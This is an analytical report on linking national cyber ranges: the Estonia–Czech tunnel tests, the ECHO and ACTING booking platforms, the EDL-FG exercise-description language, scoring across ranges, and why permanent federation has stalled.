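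A central list is convenient but risky. Vallaots examined a version of VMware, a commercial virtualisation product, that let several sites share one login service. If the service failed at one site, another did not take over automatically, and administrators could lose access to the management software. It is safer for each range to keep its own management login, even if trainees use a common one. Vallaots would let trainees restart their machines, open them remotely and restore saved copies, but do little else.

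Access lists control which traffic may pass between the ranges. A router checks each packet against a list of rules and applies the first one that matches, so a misplaced rule can allow or block far more traffic than the engineer intended. With a good list, an owner can expose the exercise network while hiding the management network and everything else in the building. Vallaots also wants a firewall at the edge of every range and a separate network for management traffic. Owners still need legal and security approval for the link.

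Unplanned traffic may be the hardest to contain. Snellings used split tunnelling, which sends packets for a partner's addresses through the tunnel and all others to the internet. This is useful when a machine has to download software, but in an exercise, an attack on a mistyped address could leave the range and hit a real computer. A safer gateway drops every packet that no rule allows, and the organisers should try to reach an outside address before they let an attacker start.

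### What happened when Estonia and the Czech Republic linked their ranges

Vallaots, then deputy chief of the Estonian range, linked it to KYPO for a master's thesis at the University of Tartu. The set-up was small, with two servers in Estonia, one in the Czech Republic and a few virtual machines. An encrypted layer 3 tunnel over the internet connected the two countries' servers. All three servers ran VMware, and an administrator in Estonia could manage the Czech server through the same web page as the Estonian ones.

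The link had an average delay of about 46 milliseconds and carried about 1.1 megabytes per second. Vallaots first used it to move virtual machines between the countries. An empty machine took 10 seconds, a Linux machine with a 16-gigabyte disk took about an hour, and a Windows machine with a 24-gigabyte disk took about 100 minutes. Most of the space on both disks was unused, and full disks would have taken roughly four and six hours.

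Vallaots then made the link worse on purpose to find out when it would stop being useful. The table gives the results for delay.

| Task | Worked well | No longer usable |
|---|---|---|
| Managing machines at the remote site | Under 150 ms | Above 5,000 ms |
| Working on a remote desktop | Under 125 ms | Above 400 ms |
| Using a machine's console through VMware | Under 200 ms | Above 2,000 ms |
| Moving a Linux or Windows machine | Succeeded at 300 ms | Failed at 350 ms |

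VMware's documentation set a limit of 150 milliseconds for moving machines, so the software performed better than documented. Delays within Europe are usually far below these limits.

Bandwidth was a bigger constraint. The test link had about 9 megabits per second. A remote desktop showing a news website used about 500 kilobytes per second, so the link could support only two people browsing at once. It could carry 17 to 20 desktops only if nobody was using them. Vallaots estimated that ranges would need at least 250 megabits per second of dedicated bandwidth to take over one another's work after a failure.

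The backup connection also performed poorly. When the main connection failed on an idle link, the backup took over and only about two packets were lost. But any file transfer or machine migration in progress when the main connection failed had to start again. Vallaots concluded that owners should not federate for the sake of protection against breakdowns, and that each should arrange its own backups.

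The thesis describes logical federation, in which software joins the ranges without a dedicated cable, as technologically "easier and more achievable than expected". The results support this for a basic connection, which one person was mostly able to build. They are much weaker evidence for an actual exercise, because no teams attacked or defended anything and both ends ran the same virtualisation product.

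Vallaots called communication between different virtualisation products one of the most complicated tasks in federation. In a side test, the open-source management tool OpenNebula could control both VMware and KVM, a free alternative, but not reliably. It could not start a KVM machine properly, and it still listed a saved copy that Vallaots had deleted in VMware, even though it could no longer restore the copy. Two administrators using different tools could therefore disagree about the state of the same machine, which would be a serious problem if a test depended on a clean reset.

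The delay was harmless for managing machines, but it could change the result of an intrusion test. At 46 milliseconds per round trip, the attacker in the invented North and South example could make about 260 password guesses a minute, compared with 6,000 on North. Testers could remove the delay by putting the attacker on the same range as the target. They could also do what Vallaots did and add delay with a standard Linux command until all the ranges are equally slow.

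### Automating the links between copies of KYPO

Setting up a tunnel by hand takes an engineer a few steps, but the number grows with every range that joins. Snellings automated these steps for KYPO with Belgium's Cylab. Since KYPO's scenarios are text files, they can include the tunnel set-up.

The user writes a short file that lists the ranges, their addresses and which of them should connect. A program then chooses the remaining settings, creates a secret key for each tunnel and produces a folder of files for every range. When KYPO builds the training network, it installs OpenVPN on the network's router and starts the tunnel. For a range that does not run KYPO, the program produces ordinary OpenVPN files that an engineer can install by hand. This matters because few countries are likely to switch platforms just to join a federation.

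The partners still have to exchange some things in advance, including the secret keys, each range's address block and the addresses of the tunnel's two ends. They have to send the keys over a secure channel, because anyone who obtained one could join the exercise or listen to it.

Snellings had only enough hardware for one copy of KYPO, so the other "range" was a single virtual machine on the same computer. The two could exchange test messages whichever side started the connection. The process needed manual work in two cases, although the thesis concludes that it is fully automated. When the outside machine started the connection, Snellings had to add a route by hand because KYPO assigns some of its addresses at random. When there were two tunnels to the same network, traffic took the wrong one until Snellings deleted a route and restarted the connection. The work shows that a scenario file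 can include its own network link, but not how two complete KYPO ranges in different countries would perform.

### How ECHO books several ranges at once

A tunnel is only useful to customers who know which ranges exist, what they can do and when they are free. ECHO's federated range puts a broker between customers and range owners to solve this problem. Oikonomou and colleagues describe the steps in the brokering process.

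A range owner, or provider, first installs a program called an agent on its range. The provider also supplies up-to-date information about what the range can do and how much of it is available, which ECHO stores in a "capacity and capability map". The provider can then publish ready-made services, such as a training scenario, in a catalogue. Companies without a range can also offer scenarios by partnering with a provider.

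A customer can order a service from the catalogue or ask for a custom one. For a custom service, the customer answers questions in a wizard, which turns the answers into a structured description that both people and programs can read. The customer and provider update this description as they negotiate, and it can become detailed enough to serve as the basis of a contract. This is useful because the customer may know only that it wants to train hospital staff, while the provider needs to know how many servers to reserve.

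The broker compares the request with the map and checks whether the resources are free on the requested dates. For a custom request, it looks first for a single provider, then for an existing group of providers, and finally for a new combination. It writes a proposal for each match, a billing component adds the price, and the customer and provider negotiate. If they agree, the broker reserves the resources.

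On the start date, the platform sends an activation request to the agent on each range. Each agent translates the request into its range's own commands and builds that range's part of the scenario. Virtual machines containing VPN software then connect the parts. These work with whichever virtualisation product a range uses, so the partners avoid some of the problems that Vallaots described. The customer logs in through each provider's own remote access system, because the platform only arranges the service.

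Deployment is only partly automatic. Oikonomou and colleagues expected manual work at every site and did not plan to eliminate it. This was realistic because a provider might have to connect a physical device or check that a scenario would not disturb other users.

### How well did ECHO test its platform?

ECHO tried the process in its electricity exercise, which needed only four VPN machines to join three companies' ranges. Every tunnel has a machine at each end, so there were presumably two tunnels instead of the three in a full mesh. Oikonomou and colleagues write that the ranges integrated easily, but they do not report how long it took, how much work staff did by hand or how the link performed. The exercise is evidence that the design can work, but other groups of ranges cannot use it to estimate the effort involved.

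ECHO also planned to use the platform for more than training. *Leveraging Cyber Ranges for Prototyping, Certification and Training*, by Mengidis, Bozhilova and colleagues, describes three demonstrations, covering training, security certification and product development. In the certification case, evaluators would use a range to attack prototypes of a monitoring tool for ships and an information-sharing platform for healthcare, then judge from the results whether the products met their security requirements.

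One product in the development case was a tool that the Greek research centre CERTH was building to scan a network, identify the services on each machine, look for weaknesses and then attack automatically. The developers would find a provider in the marketplace, sign a contract, design a target network and run the tool against it. A government could in principle order a target for an AI agent in the same way. But CERTH wanted to find out whether its tool worked, which doesn't require two ranges to give the same result.

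According to CORDIS, ECHO completed seven demonstrations, and the federated range reached technology readiness level 8 on the EU's nine-level scale. Level 8 means a system is complete and qualified, while level 9 means it has been proven in real operation. Level 8 may be a fair rating for the software, but it is little evidence of whether the marketplace could attract customers.

### A Bulgarian range joins

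*Towards a Robust and Scalable Cyber Range Federation for Sectoral Cyber/Hybrid Exercising* (2022) is the best account from a range that joined ECHO. Sharkov, Todorova and colleagues built the Red Ranger, a Bulgarian range made up of several smaller ones. One provides common services such as accounts and email, and another contains the blue team's monitoring tools. Each smaller range has its own VPN server and can run without the others, so the Red Ranger was already a small federation before it joined ECHO. The Red Ranger manages accounts centrally with FreeIPA, an open-source identity system.

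The joint scenario grew out of an April 2022 exercise that Bulgarian organisers held with the British embassy in Sofia. In it, an attacker wants to cause panic about drinking water. The attacker exploits Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw, to break into the program that monitors water quality, then finds its database password. Malicious software adds an instruction that raises every new reading, so a public map fills with red warnings although the water is clean. If the defenders remove the instruction but miss the malicious software, it puts the instruction back within an hour. To succeed, they have to prove and explain the break-in, remove both the instruction and the malicious software, and suggest how to repair the data.

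ECHO mainly added its early warning system, which gave the blue team extra tools for alerts, messages and forensic work. The water network itself ran on a single range, so federation did not make the target network larger in this case.

Sharkov and colleagues present the Red Ranger as easy to connect to ECHO because of its modular design. This is plausible, since a range with its own VPN servers and automatic deployment already has much of what ECHO requires. But ECHO funded the work, and the paper does not report how long joining took or what went wrong. It also describes some of ECHO's federation procedures as still planned. Joining would probably be much harder for an older range with one large network and a lot of manual configuration.

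### Following a request through ACTING

ACTING builds on ECHO's platform, and Christou and colleagues define the contents of the map more precisely. They distinguish a range's capabilities, which are qualities such as the ability to reproduce a ship's control system, from its capacities, which are quantities such as the number of processors or the amount of memory. A broker has to treat the two differently because it can add together the memory of two ranges, but combining two ranges that lack a satellite ground station does not provide one.

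Suppose a navy uses ACTING's process to request a two-day exercise in March, with 150 virtual machines, in which an attack on a satellite ground station disrupts a port. The navy's staff look in the service catalogue and find a port exercise without a satellite. They open the service designer, where they can drag machines and networks onto a canvas, and add a ground station. The request manager then passes the modified exercise to the broker.

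The broker checks the map. Two ranges have a suitable port, but only one of them has enough free machines, as the other has just 80. Only one range has a realistic ground station, and another customer has reserved it for those two days. The request therefore fails, even though the federation has everything the navy needs.

If a ready-made service was unavailable, ECHO's broker produced an empty proposal, and the customer had to change the request or cancel it. ACTING's broker instead offers ranked alternatives. The first might be the same exercise a week later, the second the original dates with a simpler ground station on a third range, and the third the original dates without a satellite. The navy chooses the later week. The broker checks again, the platform generates an invoice and the map shows both ranges as reserved. The two owners then receive the request and activate their parts.

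An owner can still refuse for reasons not in the map, such as a sensitive national exercise on the same equipment. In ECHO, a custom request went back to draft if no provider accepted a proposal, and the customer had to revise it. ACTING also allows negotiation and approval before the two sides complete a contract. This is necessary for military ranges, but it means that a match in the software does not guarantee a booking.

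Christou and colleagues say that the broker ranks the alternatives using predefined metrics, but they do not explain the ranking further. A simpler ground station may be a reasonable substitute in training, but it could invalidate a comparison of AI agents, because the agents would no longer face the same target. A government ordering such a comparison would need to mark some requirements as fixed, so that the broker could change the date but not the network.

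The map would also need more detail. ACTING defines capacity as measurable static resources, which leaves out anything that varies from day to day, such as the delay between two ranges. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design*, which proposes another way to match demands with ranges, includes delay but puts all delays below 100 milliseconds in one class. A 2-millisecond link and the 46-millisecond link between Estonia and the Czech Republic would therefore fall in the same class.

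Christou and colleagues have not yet quantitatively evaluated the platform, including its exercise language and automatic scoring. They present three scenarios but do not report how often the broker finds a match, how good its alternatives are or how much time it saves compared with phoning range managers. Phone calls may work quite well in a community of perhaps twenty military ranges whose managers know one another.

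### What became of ECHO's marketplace

ECHO's funding ended in early 2023, after four years, according to the European Commission. The partners had wanted the marketplace to cover its costs and perhaps make a profit. In August 2020 they began discussing how to keep ECHO's products going, and they were still discussing this in the project's last month, according to CORDIS. CORDIS does not name any organisation that agreed to run the marketplace or any paying customer.

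ACTING reused the design. Four people co-wrote both the ECHO and ACTING papers, and Sharkov, who helped build the Red Ranger, also co-wrote the ACTING one. But Christou and colleagues describe their platform as still in development and mention no providers or customers that came over from an existing ECHO marketplace. Most likely, the marketplace never became a working business, and its developers continued the work with defence money.

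## How can the same exercise be described and scored on different ranges?

Two owners can connect their ranges and still be unable to run each other's exercises, because a scenario usually depends on the software of the range where its designers built it. To solve this problem, ACTING, the defence project whose broker matches customers with ranges, has written a common file format called the Exercise Description Language – First Generation (EDL-FG). Christou and colleagues described it in May 2026, together with a system for scoring exercises that run on several ranges. EDL-FG covers more of an exercise than most earlier languages do, but Christou and colleagues do not report a test in which two different ranges built the same exercise from one file.

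### Why scenarios rarely move between ranges

Suppose the owner of a cyber range that simulates a seaport sends a scenario to a range in another country. The build file requires a machine template called "crane-control-3", which exists only on the first range. Engineers at the second range make a substitute, but the attack script fails because it logs in with a password from the original template. After they fix that, the scoring program gives every team zero because it reads logs from a folder that their range doesn't have. All three faults come from the way the first range works and have nothing to do with seaports.

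*A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution*, by Garg, Boualouache and colleagues in Luxembourg, reviews 107 publications from 2010 to 2025. It finds that many ranges store scenarios in common text formats such as YAML or JSON. These formats only specify how to arrange names and values in a file. Each platform chooses its own names, so two ranges can both use YAML and still be unable to read each other's scenarios. The files also tend to describe only the machines and networks. Designers usually put the story, goals and scoring in fields that only one platform can read, or leave them out altogether.

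A range needs at least seven kinds of information to rebuild a whole exercise:

- **Machines:** how many there are, and how much memory and processing power each has.
- **Networks:** which machines can reach one another, at which addresses and through which firewalls.
- **Software:** operating systems, applications, accounts and files.
- **Weaknesses:** the flaws and bad settings that an attacker can use.
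- **Events:** what happens, and at what time or after which other event.
- **Roles:** who attacks, who defends and who plays the ordinary users.
- **Success conditions:** what a team has to achieve, and which log or check proves it.

Researchers have written specialised languages that describe more than machines and networks. CRACK, from the EU's SPARTA project, also describes teams, weaknesses and training objectives. Before a range builds anything, a program translates the CRACK file into logical statements and checks that the planned attack paths are consistent with the objectives. CST-SDL, a language for group exercises, represents roles, goals and possible solutions as a graph.

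These languages are harder to learn than a simple YAML file, and fewer ranges have adopted them. Garg and colleagues found no scenario format that had become a widely used standard. This is a serious problem for a federation, because a range can only use a shared exercise if it can read the language. A plain format that twenty ranges support would probably help sharing more than a better one that only its inventors use.

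### VSDL: state the requirements and let a solver do the rest

The Virtual Scenario Description Language (VSDL) is an earlier attempt from the University of Genoa, described in *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020). It is meant to make new scenarios quick to produce, because trainees learn less from one they have seen before. The designer states the requirements the network must meet, and software works out the details.

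In the paper's example, the designer asks for a mobile phone with a disk of at most 8 gigabytes, a processor no faster than 2 gigahertz and one of two versions of Android. VSDL's compiler turns each requirement into a mathematical constraint:

disk < 8,192 megabytes
processor < 2,048 megahertz

The compiler adds constraints for the available resources. For instance, a scenario cannot use more processors than the user's quota on the cloud platform allows. The compiler also adds rules that every scenario should obey, such as that two machines on the same network cannot share an address.

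A program called an SMT solver then searches for values that meet all the constraints. If none exist, the requirements either contradict each other or exceed the quota, and the designer can find out which by running the solver again without the quota. If the solver finds a solution, VSDL converts it into scripts for two common tools, Terraform, which creates cloud networks, and Packer, which creates machine images. VSDL writes a separate Terraform script for each moment when the network has to change.

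Solvers tend to return the smallest values that work. The phone got the minimum disk and processor for a mobile device, and a server that needed more than 200 gigabytes of disk got one megabyte more than that. These values do little harm, but the same tendency caused trouble with timing. The designer wanted the phone to leave the laboratory network during the exercise, but specified only that it should leave before minute 40. The solver set the departure at minute 1. Costa and colleagues point out that it could also have set it at minute 0, in which case the phone would never have joined the network. They regard this as a sign that the designer has specified too little.

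The solver's freedom also matters when two ranges use the same file. A VSDL designer can require that a machine "suffers from" a particular flaw, identified by its number in the US National Vulnerability Database. VSDL replaces the number with a list of software known to have the flaw, and the solver can pick any entry. In the paper's example, the list includes several versions of a basic Linux library and some Oracle products. Two ranges with different quotas or solvers could therefore build different targets from one file, and both would be correct. This variation is welcome in training, but it would undermine a comparison of scores.

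VSDL covers the first four of the seven listed items and can also change the network at set times. It does not describe attack steps or ordinary network traffic, which its creators left for later.

### How EDL-FG describes an exercise

According to Cylab's *Advanced European platform and network of Cybersecurity training and exercises centres*, ACTING has 28 partners from 13 EU member states and the support of six defence ministries. A scenario language was one of the project's original aims.

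An EDL-FG file is written in YAML, and a program checks it against a schema before any range uses it. The schema defines which fields the file must contain and what kind of value belongs in each. The check can catch a missing address or a word where there should be a number, but it can't show that the exercise makes sense or that an attacker could complete it.

The top layer of the language is the service, which is what a customer orders. A service contains one or more units, and a unit can be a course, a discussion-based exercise or a scenario on a range. Each range scenario has a set of assets (its machines, networks and any special equipment) and what Christou and colleagues call a screenplay, which is made up of storylines. Each storyline consists of events, an event leads to one or more injects, and an inject leads to the actions the designers expect from participants.

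EDL-FG borrows much of its vocabulary from existing standards:

| Standard | What it is | What EDL-FG uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Data Exchange Model | A common vocabulary for objects and events in cyberspace | Machines, networks, data flows and effects |
| MITRE ATT&CK | A catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques | Labelling the steps of an attack |
| MITRE D3FEND | A catalogue of defensive techniques | Labelling the countermeasures |
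| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A list of types of software and hardware weakness | Stating what is wrong with a target |
| High Level Architecture | A framework for running several simulators together | Keeping tools and physical devices in step |
| TOSCA | A standard for describing cloud applications | Showing how machines and services depend on one another |
| NICE framework | A US catalogue of cybersecurity roles and skills | Linking people to tasks and learning objectives |

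Reusing these standards makes sense, because security staff already know many of the labels and a range may have tools that use them. ACTING adds the links between them. The entry for a phishing attack, for example, can point to the ATT&CK technique, the weakness it exploits, the machines it affects, a suitable defence and the role that should respond. A designer could use these links to find a role that has nothing to do for the first three hours of an exercise.

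The existing standards did not cover everything a range needs, so ACTING added fields for the conditions that trigger an event, the behaviour of simulated users, scoring, and partly simulated equipment.

### From a file to a running exercise

The fragment below is invented. It uses simplified field names instead of ACTING's own, but it follows the same layers.

```yaml
service: port-exercise
unit:
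  name: harbour-office
  weight: 80
  networks:
    - name: office
      addresses: 10.20.1.0/24
  machines:
    - name: web-server
      network: office
      image: debian-web-12
      weakness: CWE-307      # no limit on failed logins
    - name: attacker
      network: office
      image: attack-tools
  storyline:
    - event: password-attack
      technique: T1110       # ATT&CK: brute force
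      starts: 15             # minutes into the exercise
      inject:
        from: attacker
        target: web-server
      expected-action:
        role: Incident Response
        defence: D3-ITF      # D3FEND: inbound traffic filtering
        metric:
          type: time
          reference: 10      # minutes
          weight: 20
```

Software first checks the file against the schema. It would reject the file if the designer had entered "high" as a weight, because a weight has to be a number. With a rule about cross-references, it could also reject the file if an attack targeted "mail-server", because the file defines no machine with that name.

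ACTING's translator then turns the description into instructions software can carry out. The receiving range creates the office network, starts the two machines and, after 15 minutes, launches the password attack. Its scoring software records when the attack starts and when a trainee blocks the attacker's address.

The range still has to fill several gaps. "debian-web-12" is only the name of an image, so the range needs its own copy or has to get one from the sender. CWE-307 is a type of weakness that many products can have, so the file requires a server that allows unlimited login attempts but doesn't specify the login page or the strength of the administrator's password. In VSDL, the designer could name a specific flaw instead.

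Different ranges may also run the same attack differently. Garg and colleagues found that most scenario languages label an attacker's technique without giving the exact commands. The label T1110, for example, means guessing passwords, but one range might try ten a minute and another a thousand. Defenders on the second range would see far more alerts and have less time before the attacker got in. A designer who wanted the same attack on every range would have to specify the tool, the password list and the speed.

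Range owners can adopt EDL-FG without giving up the format they already use. *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) describes a range built with ACTING funding that uses its own YAML format to describe machines, networks and weaknesses. The paper does not mention EDL-FG. To use ACTING's files, such a range would need a translator between the two formats, even though both are YAML.

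A common language reduces the number of translators needed. Ten ranges that each have their own format would need 90 one-way translators to exchange scenarios directly, because each range has nine partners. With a common language they need 20, one for importing and one for exporting at each range. The saving depends on the translators preserving the details of the exercise, and somebody has to update them whenever a range or the language changes.

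### Exchanging events while an exercise runs

A scenario file describes an exercise before it starts. If the exercise also uses a military simulator, the range and the simulator have to exchange information while the exercise runs.

The High Level Architecture, which the US Defense Department created in the 1990s, lets separate simulators take part in one simulation by using a shared vocabulary called a federation object model. Most such vocabularies cover aircraft, vehicles and weapons, so the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) developed the Cyber Data Exchange Model for cyber events and objects. A version for the High Level Architecture followed in November 2024. SISO's announcement, *Publication of Cyber FOM and SIRL User's Guide* (Rowe, 2024), states that the model should carry information in both directions between ranges, cyber simulations and conventional military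 simulators. EDL-FG takes its basic classes from the model and from a companion guide to the model's structure and use, which SISO announced in *Publication of Cyber DEM BONES and EW DEM Study Group Final Report* (Rowe, 2024).

There is some evidence that the model works between simulators. Dingemanse, Drop and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating existing Cyber Ranges and Cyber Tools into LVC Simulations*, tested it at CWIX, NATO's interoperability event. They connected a control display from the Dutch research institute TNO to the company Hadean's simulated city, where people carried phones that connected to base stations. The two programs exchanged about 200 objects, each of which sent an update every second. When the testers blocked a connection by sending a command, the connection turned red on the display, and they could restore it afterwards.

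Dingemanse and colleagues found no major shortcomings in the model, but they acknowledge that their tests were not very demanding. They also planned to test whether sending an attack labelled with an ATT&CK number had the same effect as sending the direct command, but their results don't include the outcome. The model is awkward for large networks because it has no simple way to record that a device belongs to a network. Strictly, the designer has to link every device to every other, which would take 4,950 links for 100 devices.

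Neither program in this test was a cyber range, and connecting a real range is harder. In a simulator, one command can set the capacity of a link to zero. On a range, the link fails because real traffic overwhelms it, and software has to detect the failure and report it in the model's terms.

The researchers considered two ways to do this. Engineers could add an interface to every application on the range, but that would take a lot of work, and many applications don't allow it. Or the simulator could take its information from a central platform where defenders report what they find. This needs only one interface, but any attack the defenders missed would be absent from the simulation. The researchers tried the second approach with four reports from other CWIX participants and extracted the devices, applications and locations. Information flowed only from the reports to the simulation. They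 describe this as a first exploratory step, so ACTING's use of the SISO model does not yet mean that its ranges can connect to military simulators.

### Scoring one exercise on several ranges

ACTING divides scoring between the ranges and its central platform. A collector on each range gathers data on what participants do and matches each action to a person. An aggregator on the central platform combines the data from all the ranges, calculates scores and shows them to the instructor almost immediately. It also produces reports and suggests further training.

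The aggregator gets its rules from an EDL-FG file, which lists what to measure, the reference solution and where on the range to find the data. There are four types of metric:

- **Time** measures how long an activity takes, such as turning on a firewall.
- **Quantity** counts correct actions, such as the number of commands.
- **Sequence** compares the trainee's commands and their order with a model solution, and accepts approximate matches.
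- **Task** checks whether the trainee has finished something, such as blocking a particular port.

The platform combines the metrics into a score for each unit, and the unit scores into a score for the whole service. In Christou and colleagues' sample file, a unit has a weight of 80 and each hint deducts 10 points. One of the unit's metrics counts commands in Yamcs, a program for controlling spacecraft, and has a reference value of 20, a weight of 10 and a deduction of 5.

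They don't give the full formula, so the following example makes some assumptions. All scores are out of 100, the platform takes weighted averages, and a team loses 5 points for every minute over the reference time or every command below the reference number. The team in the harbour office performs as follows:

| Metric | What the team did | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Blocked the attacker after 15 minutes (reference 10) | 75 | 20% | 15 |
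| Quantity | Entered 16 correct commands (reference 20) | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Sequence | Matched 60 percent of the model solution | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Task | Closed the right port | 100 | 40% | 40 |

The contributions add up to 81. The team asked for one hint, which costs 10 points, so its score for the unit is 71.

The service also has a second unit, a written question about how the attacker got in. ACTING's software marks essays with this formula:

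ES = 0.8 SimS + 0.1 SpellS + 0.1 ClarS

ES is the essay score. SimS measures how similar the answer is to a model answer, SpellS is the score for spelling and ClarS is the score for clarity. To measure similarity, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software compares the two lists. The clarity score combines measures of readability, sentence structure and grammar. If an answer scores 0.9 for similarity, 1 for spelling and 0.6 for clarity, then:

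ES = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.88

The essay scored 88 out of 100, and the harbour unit scored 71. If the harbour unit has a weight of 80 and the essay a weight of 20, the team's score for the whole service is 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 88 = 74.4. Without the hint, it would have been 82.4.

The essay formula could easily give a high similarity score to a wrong answer that contains almost the same words as the model answer. Suppose the model answer is that the attacker broke into the web server and then reached the database, but the trainee swaps the web server and the database. An instructor who gave that answer zero would reduce the team's total from 74.4 to 56.8. The researchers set the weights using a public collection of short answers, but they do not report how closely the software agrees with human markers.

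Up to a fifth of the essay score depends on spelling and clarity, and one of the clarity measures is a readability test for English. Teams in a multinational exercise could therefore lose points for writing in a second language. Instructors who care only about the diagnosis would do better to ask a multiple-choice question or mark the essays themselves.

The sequence metric can also be unfair, because a trainee who solves the problem by a method the designers didn't think of may score badly, even with approximate matching. The task metric avoids this because it depends only on the result, which also makes it the most natural of the four for scoring AI agents.

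Comparing scores between countries also requires identical scoring rules. ACTING lets the manager of a service adjust the metrics before an exercise. If a second country dropped the penalty for hints and gave the two units equal weight, the same performance would score 84.5 instead of 74.4. Partners who want to compare teams should agree on one scoring file and attach its version number to every result.

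The collectors also need to use synchronized clocks. If an attack starts on one range and the defenders respond on another, an error in either clock changes the measured response time. For example, if the clock on the attacker's range is three minutes fast, a 12-minute response would be recorded as 9 minutes, and a team that missed the 10-minute target would appear to have met it. If a collector can't find a log, the aggregator needs to mark the result as missing, because a zero would suggest that the team had done nothing.

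### Three demonstration scenarios

ACTING uses three scenarios to show the range of exercises that its platform can support.

In the first, an attacker leaves infected USB sticks where staff of a joint headquarters will find them. The malware spreads through the command network, and the attacker changes calendars, supply records, maintenance schedules and the reported positions of units. Commanders have to work out that their information is wrong while they are using it to coordinate land and naval forces.

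The second scenario combines space and shipping. It has one storyline about false satellite navigation signals and another about a ransomware attack, so both satellite operators and ships' crews have tasks. The published screenshot of the scoring system comes from this scenario and shows one trainee's results for a single unit.

The third scenario takes place at a military base, where an intruder is after classified information. Participants look for unusual logins, trace the intruder's path, isolate the affected machines and report up the chain of command. Organisers use injects to make the leak steadily worse. The plan in KIOS CoE's *ACTING project* had been for the third scenario to be a cascading attack on civilian services, and a figure in the 2026 paper still has that title. The civilian scenario may have continued on the smart-energy range, where an attack on a home solar installation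 ends in a power shortage at a military base.

The scenarios are evidence that designers can describe quite different exercises on one platform. Christou and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how long the exercises took to build or whether the automatic scores matched instructors' judgements. They leave quantitative evaluation to future work.

### What a shared file leaves to each range

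A shared file can specify the design of an exercise, so that two ranges using the same version have the same machine list, planned events and scoring rules. If one owner changes something, the other can find the change by comparing the two files line by line. This is better than sending a written description, which engineers at each range would interpret in their own way.

The file has much less control over how the running exercise behaves. In *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds*, Tarman, Rollins and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a different testbed. They warn that even minor differences in set-up, configuration and components can affect the results. Two ranges that loaded the same EDL-FG file would still differ in hardware speed, network delay and machine images.

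An exercise can also change after it has started. ACTING's simulated users follow a timetable from the scenario, but a trainer can alter their behaviour during the run, which is useful when a class is struggling. However, if the trainer on one range delays a phishing email by half an hour, the two ranges are no longer running the same exercise. ACTING's developers also plan scenarios that become easier or harder depending on how well trainees do. Organisers would have to turn this feature off to compare results across ranges.

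Garg and colleagues suggest packaging the scenario file with the exact machine images and any threat data it uses. This would remove many of the differences between targets, but the packages would be large and slow to transfer. Some owners could not send their images because the contents are classified or the software licence forbids it. Physical equipment, such as a crane controller, could not be included in the package.

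Partners could check the remaining differences with a scripted trainee, a program that performs the same actions at the same times on every range. It should get the same score everywhere. If it scored 81 on one range and 66 on another, the owners would know that the gap came from the ranges or their collectors, and could look for the cause before comparing real teams.

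## What has slowed permanent federation?

European defence ministries showed in 2019 that they could link their ranges, but there is no public sign that they have kept a link running since. The likely causes are the need for security approval, the lack of a lasting budget for running a federation, and weak demand for live links, while technology explains little. Governments have published too little to show how much each of the three likely causes mattered.

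Christou and colleagues list governance, trust, legal limits and sustainability as obstacles to federation. They also cite a 2026 review by Lal, Yamin and Spathoulas, *Navigating Cyber Range Federations*, for the view that federation is a technological, operational and organisational problem. CYNET adds data protection, coordination across borders and finding enough skilled staff. These lists show what can go wrong, but not which problems actually delayed a project. The EDA's 2013 predictions are more helpful because they can be checked.

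### What the EDA expected to go wrong

The European Defence Agency's staff target lists eight risks, each with possible remedies. The table compares them with what happened.

| Risk listed in 2013 | Proposed remedies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff to draft the agreements | Allow more time, or give a task to several countries | Agreements came late, but the reason is unknown |
| Legal work delays the project | Involve lawyers early, reuse existing memoranda | Memorandum about four years late |
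| No resources to run the platforms from day to day | Include running costs in the business case, look into EDA support | No permanent service reported |
| Countries leave because of the effort or rival initiatives, such as NATO's | Keep costs low, adapt the project | Five of the original eight had left by 2021, for unknown reasons |
| National users leave too little range time | Check actual use, renegotiate | No published figures |
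| Agreements don't work in daily practice | Allow time, set up a governing body | Governance model developed, but no regular use reported |
| Reorganisation in ministries or the EDA causes delays | Plan and authorise work in advance | Unknown |
| Late work costs the project momentum and political support | Meet the deadlines, keep decision makers informed | Deadlines missed, and membership fell from eleven to eight |

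The countries expected trouble with people, agreements and priorities, and none of the eight risks is technical. The public record mostly fits their predictions, but some were easy to get right because multinational defence projects often run late. The proposed remedy for missed deadlines, "Meet the deadlines", was also weak.

The dates suggest that legal work was not the main cause. Most of the memorandum's four-year delay came before the project started in May 2017, and six countries signed less than two years after that. The project also had a legal and operational governance model by the end of 2019, according to the European Defence Agency (2021). If a lack of legal documents had been the main obstacle, regular linked exercises should have followed. However, the harder legal work may have remained, because a statement of intent is much easier to sign than an agreement to accept liability.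 Legal preparation could also have delayed the project's launch.

### Technology makes a permanent link expensive, not impossible

One engineer built a basic link between Estonia and the Czech Republic in 2017, and the Helsinki exercise joined several ranges two years later. SimSpace, a range vendor, reports that Slovenia and Croatia have more recently connected separate national environments and trained as a single force. SimSpace is describing its own customers, and if both countries used its platform, they avoided the hardest technical problem.

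Ranges that run different software are hard to join. Nicodème warns in a thesis that such a federation may need custom fixes and staff who understand every system in it. Engineers can probably connect almost anything in principle, but Nicodème points out that the members might not accept an integration that takes ten years, a figure given as an illustration rather than an estimate.

A permanent federation also needs more connections than a demonstration does. Nicodème recommends two gateways at each site, so that a single failure doesn't cut a range off. By the thesis's formula, eight ranges would then need 112 tunnels in a full mesh, where every site connects directly to every other, or 28 if every site connected through a central one. Whenever a new member joined a full mesh, every existing owner would have to set up new tunnels. This is a lot of maintenance for a few exercises a year,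 but software can automate much of it.

### What a country exposes when it links its range

Network designs are the most obvious secret that a linked range can expose. If a navy exercises on a faithful copy of its supply network, a partner on the range can see which software the navy uses, how it separates its networks and which route the red team took through them. A more realistic copy makes the exercise more useful, but it is also more dangerous to share because it reveals more about the real network.

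Federation also exposes the attackers' tools. A partner that records the traffic could study an attack, copy it or write a rule to detect it. If the attack uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the recording alone may reveal it. *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues, 2026) calls for controls on what researchers can bring into a range and take out of it, to stop leaks of private tools, confidential data and newly discovered weaknesses.

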